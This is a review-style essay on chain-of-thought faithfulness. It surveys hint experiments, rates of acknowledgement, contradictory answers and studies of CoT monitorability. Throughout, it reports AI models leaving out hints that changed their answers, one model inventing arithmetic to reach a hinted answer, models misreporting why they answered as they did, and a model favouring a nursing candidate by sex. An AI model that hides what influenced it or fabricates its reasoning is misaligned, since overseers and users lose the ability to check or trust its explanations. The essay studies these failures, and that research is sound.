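|---|---|---|
| Influence | A pair's place in the row | "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is D" |
| Change in the outcome | Shoppers favour pairs on the right | The model switches from B to D |
| Explanation | The pair's quality | An argument for D |
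| Omission | Position | The professor |
| Evidence of influence | The choices of the whole group | The same model's answers with and without the hint |
| Follow-up question | Virtually everyone denied that position mattered | Researchers usually just read the text |

The shoppers may never have thought about the position of the stockings, whereas the professor's opinion is in the model's input the whole time it is writing. The professor's opinion is also quite a good reason to choose D, while nobody would prefer a pair of stockings because of its position. If models can have reasons at all, a model that follows the professor without saying so may be leaving out its best reason for the answer.

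### How often models mention the hint

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models trained to reason in writing with six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with each hint, which always pointed to a wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential only if the model switched to the hinted answer. This happened 10,276 times with the five hints that added text to the question. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

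| What the hint said | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model had given this answer before | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% |
| Tags in the question listed it as the answer | 69.9% |
| The grading software expected it | 77.7% |
| It came from an answer key, accessed without permission | 79.4% |

The overall rate was 69.7%, but it ranged from 39.7% for one model to 89.9% for another, and larger models did not score consistently higher. The models acknowledged the stolen answer key hint more often than the professor hint, which is surprising if they tend to hide misconduct. But Young's version of the answer key hint explicitly told the model to use the information, which may have made the hint harder to leave out.

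DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's. *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reported 59% using a hint about a professor. Young's hints were more explicit than Anthropic's, and the model may have changed between the tests.

Results also depend on the scoring method. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the same 10,276 texts in three ways and got overall rates of 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7%. For the professor hint, a method based mostly on mentions gave 97.3%, while scoring by Claude Sonnet 4, based on signs that the reasoning depended on the hint, gave 53.9%. A text can report the professor's opinion and then argue for D as if the opinion had played no part. Similarly, Ines could mention that she saw flat A last without realizing that it mattered. One model, Qwen3.5-27B,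 came first under the lenient method and seventh under the strict one, so a ranking of models by faithfulness may partly reflect how they phrase things.

Recent models still often omit hints that influenced their answers. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, found that Qwen3.5-9B mentioned an influential hint 22.5% of the time and Gemma 4 12B only 12%. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) found that all eleven models it tested sometimes followed a simple hint without mentioning it, some about ten times as often as others. When using the hint required some working out, most models rarely followed it without mentioning it, which fits the limits on how much they can reason without writing.

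### Hints that happen to be right

Most hint tests use wrong hints and count only the cases where the answer changes. Cornish and Rogers (2025), in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, counted every case. They gave 445 puzzles about the order of objects, such as birds on a branch, to DeepSeek-R1 and added a "dev note" saying that the correct answer was (A), which was true for some of the puzzles.

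| | Hint was right (146 puzzles) | Hint was wrong (299 puzzles) |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the hint | 1.4% | 94.6% |
| Rechecked its answer without a hint | 62.3% | 62.9% |
| Rechecked its answer with the hint | 45.2% | 99.7% |

The wrong hint changed DeepSeek-R1's answer from a correct one to (A) in only 31 cases, and the model mentioned the hint in 30 of them. In one case, it concluded that (B) was correct, noted that the developer disagreed, and answered (A) anyway. If Cornish and Rogers had counted only the 31 changed answers, the model would have scored 97%.

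A wrong hint gives the model a contradiction to discuss, which a right hint doesn't. People are probably similar. If Ines has already chosen flat A when a friend tells her to take it, she may not think to mention the friend's advice.

It could be that the model solved these easy puzzles without using the right hints, in which case leaving them out was harmless. Cornish and Rogers reply that ignoring a hint is itself a choice, which a faithful account should report. This asks too much, because nobody lists everything they disregarded. The fall in rechecking is better evidence. It suggests that the right hints led the model to skip a check on about 25 of the 146 puzzles. The hints made little difference to the answers, since the model had solved all but one of the 445 puzzles without help, but on harder puzzles a skipped check could let a mistake through. (The researchers detected rechecking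 from phrases like "double-check", so they measured only what the model wrote.)

### Contradictory answers without a planted hint

Models can also leave out influences that nobody planted. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" A model that says yes to both, or no to both, contradicts itself. To exclude occasional slips, the researchers asked each question ten times. They counted a pair only if the model answered one version much more accurately than the other, and the difference matched a general lean towards yes or no on that type of question.

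GPT-4o-mini failed on 13.5% of pairs and DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on two pairs (0.04%) when it had up to 1,024 tokens for reasoning. With up to 64,000 tokens, it failed slightly more often, partly because it made up reasons for answering yes or no to some questions it had previously declined to answer. These models are now old, and the best hardly ever failed, so the result shows that such contradictions happen, not that they are common today.

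In one example, the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It said no in 198 of 200 attempts, explaining in one that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. By that reasoning, the salt flat is south of the river. But when they asked whether it was, the model said no in 126 of 200 attempts, arguing in one that "south" means little for places on different continents. The model hadn't raised that objection to the first question, where it applies equally.

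Perhaps the model leaned towards "no" and then found an argument to fit. Or perhaps the order of the names brought a different argument to mind, which determined its answer. In that case, the model would resemble Professor Moody, whose moods change what he notices in an essay. Its text would give a real reason for its answer but leave out why that reason came up. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge a similar possibility, that the wording changes which facts a model recalls. They favour the first explanation, partly because a probe could detect some of the bias inside the model before it started to reason. This is some evidence for their view, but an early bias might still work by steering the model towards certain facts. On either explanation, the text leaves out the effect of the order of the names.

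### Why Barez and colleagues don't count the text as an explanation

For Barez and colleagues, a chain of thought is faithful only if it discloses all the relevant causes and the answer depends on its steps. If a professor's opinion changed the answer, a chain of thought that omits that opinion fails their standard, however good the rest of its argument is.

Barez and colleagues set a high standard for chains of thought because people rely on them. Of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought, they estimate that 244 treated them as a way to interpret the model. These included 16 of the 42 papers on medicine and 17 of the 27 on autonomous systems. A doctor who reads a sensible argument for a diagnosis may not realize that the model relied on an irrelevant feature of the scan. Barez and colleagues would still use chains of thought to communicate with people, but wouldn't trust them as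 explanations without some other check.

One of their examples is much worse than an omission. Researchers added the hint "the answer is 4" to a trigonometry problem, and the model wrote a derivation that used invented arithmetic to reach 4. An analysis of the model's internals suggested that these steps had little effect on the answer. The text therefore presented a calculation as the source of an answer that came from the hint. A hint test would score this derivation the same as a sound argument for D that didn't mention the professor.

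### Whether the test confuses two faults

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a short text can't include everything that happens in a large network, so it may omit the hint and still describe part of the process correctly. In their view, such a text is incomplete, and it is a mistake to score it as unfaithful, as the hint test does.

The first experiments confirmed that models do badly on the test. They used three fairly small models, three sets of questions and three kinds of hint: a professor's opinion, tags containing the answer, and black squares marking an option. In every combination, when a hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the texts failed to acknowledge it. With two larger models, the lowest failure rate was 65%.

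They then gave these failed texts other tests. One test replaced the whole text with three dots. A text passed if this changed the answer, because it must then have contributed something. The share that passed depended heavily on the model and hint. On one set of questions with the black-squares hint, 47 of 65 texts from Qwen3-32B passed. On another set with the professor hint, none of the 83 texts from Gemma 3 4B passed.

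In another test, researchers trained the model to forget a single step of its reasoning, then had it answer the question without writing anything out. The text passed if this changed the answer for at least one step. In every setting with Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the texts the researchers could test passed.

Passing these tests shows that a text isn't idle in the sense of Sandis's test for reasons, but not that it describes the process correctly. A model might invent a bad argument for the hinted answer, read it back and become more confident in that answer. Replacing the argument with dots would then change the result. Long texts also pass the forgetting test more easily, because one relevant step is enough.

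Zaman and Srivastava's best evidence comes from separating the hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the reasoning text. They did this by combining a question from one run with reasoning from another.

| Question | Reasoning | Probability of D |
|---|---|---|
| Without the hint | Written without the hint | 10% |
| With the hint | Written without the hint | 30% |
| Without the hint | Written with the hint | 45% |

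Here the hint adds 20 percentage points directly. The reasoning it led the model to write adds 35 points, even when the model can no longer see the hint. With the professor hint, the effect through the text was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, although the texts never mentioned the hint. The direct effect was usually larger than the effect through the text with the answer tags, and usually smaller with the black squares.

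This means the stated steps helped produce the answer. Whether that makes them a better explanation depends on how the hint changed the reasoning. In one of the paper's examples, a model reinterpreted an "electrical path" as a physical path that must stay clear. In others, it made factual errors or skipped options it would otherwise have considered. The model might never have written the stated steps without the hint.

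For someone checking the answer, a hint that works through the written argument is still better than one that affects the answer only directly. Even a reader who doesn't know about the professor can notice that the argument confuses an electrical path with a footpath. If the hint acts directly, the argument may have no flaws before the last line, or may have no bearing on the answer, and finding its mistakes may not reveal why the model chose D.

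Training can change whether a hint affects a model's answer through its written reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes models that learned arithmetic with hints that were right 75% of the time, so they could do fairly well just by copying. After changes to the training, the models mentioned the hints much more often. Their answers also depended more on the hint as it appeared in the reasoning text, so the mentions were not just a phrase the models had learned to add.

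### Sixteen attempts to mention the hint

Zaman and Srivastava also argue that if a model omits a hint only because its text is a compressed summary, it should mention the hint in some other responses. They generated 128 responses to each question, kept those that followed the hint, and estimated how often at least one of k responses would acknowledge it. For Gemma 3 4B with the professor hint, the estimate rose to nearly 90% with 16 responses. The other small models stayed below 50%. Extra responses made little difference with the tags and the black squares.

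The rise is less informative than it looks. If attempts are independent and each mentions the hint with probability p, the probability that at least one of k attempts mentions it is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which increases with k for any p strictly between 0 and 1.

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 16 attempts | 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 34% | 81% | 97% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 4% | 15% | 28% |
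| 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 3.2% |

A model that omits the hint nine times out of ten has about an 81% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. The figure is the same whether the responses that omit it are compressed summaries, inventions or a mixture of both. A user normally sees only one response, and if that response omits the hint, the other 15 don't show why.

Zaman and Srivastava recognize this problem and reply that a steady rise fits incomplete reporting but not occasional, random honesty. But the chance of at least one mention can never fall as attempts increase, and it rises steadily whenever each attempt has some chance of producing a mention.

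They also point out that the curves differ between hints. If mentions were random, they argue, the curves should all grow in a similar way and differ only in their base rates. But different base rates alone can produce both a steep curve and one that looks flat, as the top and bottom rows of the table show. In their single-attempt results on one set of questions, Gemma acknowledged the professor in 17% of cases and the tags in 0.4%. At those rates, 16 independent attempts would include at least one acknowledgement 95% of the time for the professor and 7% for the tags. These figures are approximate because real questions vary, but they roughly match the pattern without any assumption about why the model omits hints.

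Scoring errors may also contribute. The researchers used another model to judge whether each text acknowledged the hint, and checked it against human labels on 100 cases. Only 36% of the texts it flagged did acknowledge the hint, and it wrongly flagged about 11% of those that didn't. If such errors were independent, a set of 16 texts that didn't acknowledge the hint would have a more than 80% chance of including at least one false flag. The judge flagged very little when the hint was tags or black squares, so its errors can't be equally common for every kind of hint. Perhaps most of its false flags were on texts that named the professor without saying he influenced the answer.

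If repeated sampling shows that a model sometimes writes that it followed the professor, then the model can put that influence into words, so inability doesn't explain why it omits the influence at other times. The difference in reporting between hints suggests that models can report some influences much more easily than others, or are more inclined to report them. Repeated sampling doesn't show whether a particular explanation that omits the hint is true but incomplete.

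### When an omission makes the account misleading

Suppose a model recommends flat A to Ines and writes only that it is close to her work. The model has also read that A's landlord pays the agency a commission, and this influenced its recommendation as much as seeing A last influenced Ines's own choice. In the clear win, the model would have recommended A without the commission, so the omission didn't hide what decided the matter. In the narrow win, the commission changed the recommendation, so Ines would be acting on advice she would not otherwise have received. The model's explanation is the same in both cases, and all of it can be true.

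If the model adds, "I ignored the commission," the account is false in both cases, because the commission counted even when it didn't decide the outcome. Hint tests seldom uncover denials like this because they only check whether the model mentions the hint. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a more detailed test. Researchers insert a thought into the model's reasoning, such as a concern about how pseudoscience uses Einstein's name, so that the model leaves Einstein out of its answer. They then ask the model why it left him out, and score separately whether it discloses the thought, gives a specific but wrong cause, or says something vague about "multiple factors". Giving a wrong cause is misreporting, while a vague reply only omits the real cause.

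Whether an omission matters also depends on how the reader uses the explanation. Someone with a complete proof can check each step, and the proof is just as valid if the model first got the answer from a professor. But a patient who can't check a diagnosis relies on the argument as evidence that the model weighed the symptoms. If the answer came from a stray remark in the prompt, the argument isn't evidence of that, even if the diagnosis happens to be right.

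Other readers want to know whether the model treats people fairly. In an example that Luo and colleagues reproduce, GPT-3.5 chose between two candidates for a nursing job. It preferred the woman in 74% of attempts, and when the researchers swapped the candidates' sexes, it preferred the candidate who was now a woman in 70%. Its explanations often cited age and personal qualities but never sex. As with Frank, who gave Arno the job, the model may have weighed the factors it cited. The rejected man would still need to know why it gave them more weight for the woman.

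Some readers want to predict what the model will do next. Luo and colleagues selected questions where a hint had changed the answer, then had an observer model predict answers to related questions. The observer did worse with Gemma 4 12B's explanations than with the answers alone. It also did worse with Qwen3.5-9B's explanations, but that difference could have been due to chance. Karvonen and colleagues describe ordinary conversations in which a chain of thought gives no wrong cause but omits an important part of the decision, so a reader can't use it to predict what the model will do.

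It also matters which text people see. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched the models' reasoning and their final answers separately for words connected with the hint. When a model gave the hinted answer, such words appeared in the reasoning but not the final answer in 55.4% of cases, and in neither in 11.8%. For GPT-OSS-120B, none of the 819 final answers contained them, although 93% of its chains of thought did. The search terms included common words such as "source" and "evaluation", so some matches in the long reasoning texts were probably coincidences. Even so, anyone who read only the final answers would have missed many hints that the models had written about.

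### Asking the same question again

Researchers can ask a model the same question with and without the hint, and the model won't remember the first attempt, so they can often identify the individual answers that the hint changed. They can't make a shopper forget the stockings and choose again with the pairs in a different order. In the word-pair study, Nisbett and Wilson could only estimate how many students the cue had influenced, not which ones.

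Even with a model, one rerun isn't always enough, because many models' answers vary by chance. Suppose 10% of answers switch to D when the professor recommends it, but 2% would have switched to D on a second attempt anyway. About a fifth of the switches then don't depend on the hint, and the explanations given for them may be accurate even though they don't credit it. The Anthropic study adjusted its scores for this. *CRoS* (2026) reduces the problem by using wrong hints, choosing questions that the model gets right without them, and leaving the questions open-ended, so that the model is unlikely to give the hinted answer by chance. Asking each question many times also helps, as in the 200 attempts about the salt flat.

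Researchers can also look inside the model, but they may not find the mechanism behind a hint's effect. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied hints from an authority and had a monitor sort changed answers from unchanged ones. The monitor sorted a small set perfectly, but so did a simple rule that used only the final answer, so the monitor's success didn't show that the reasoning text was informative. Seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the hints' effect. The researchers note that this doesn't rule out such a mechanism or show that the texts were unfaithful.

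Luo and colleagues use reruns to keep factors the explanation omitted from influencing the answer, not just to detect them. A helper model lists the facts in the question, removes those that the first explanation didn't cite as reasons, and asks the original model again. If the explanation never mentioned the professor, for example, the helper deletes the professor from the question. On the hint questions, the correlation between how much a factor affected Qwen's answers and how often Qwen's explanations cited it rose from 0.27 to 0.87. The method works only for factors that the helper can identify and remove. It could delete the landlord's commission from Ines's question, but it couldn't remove the order of the two flats, because one has to be listed first.
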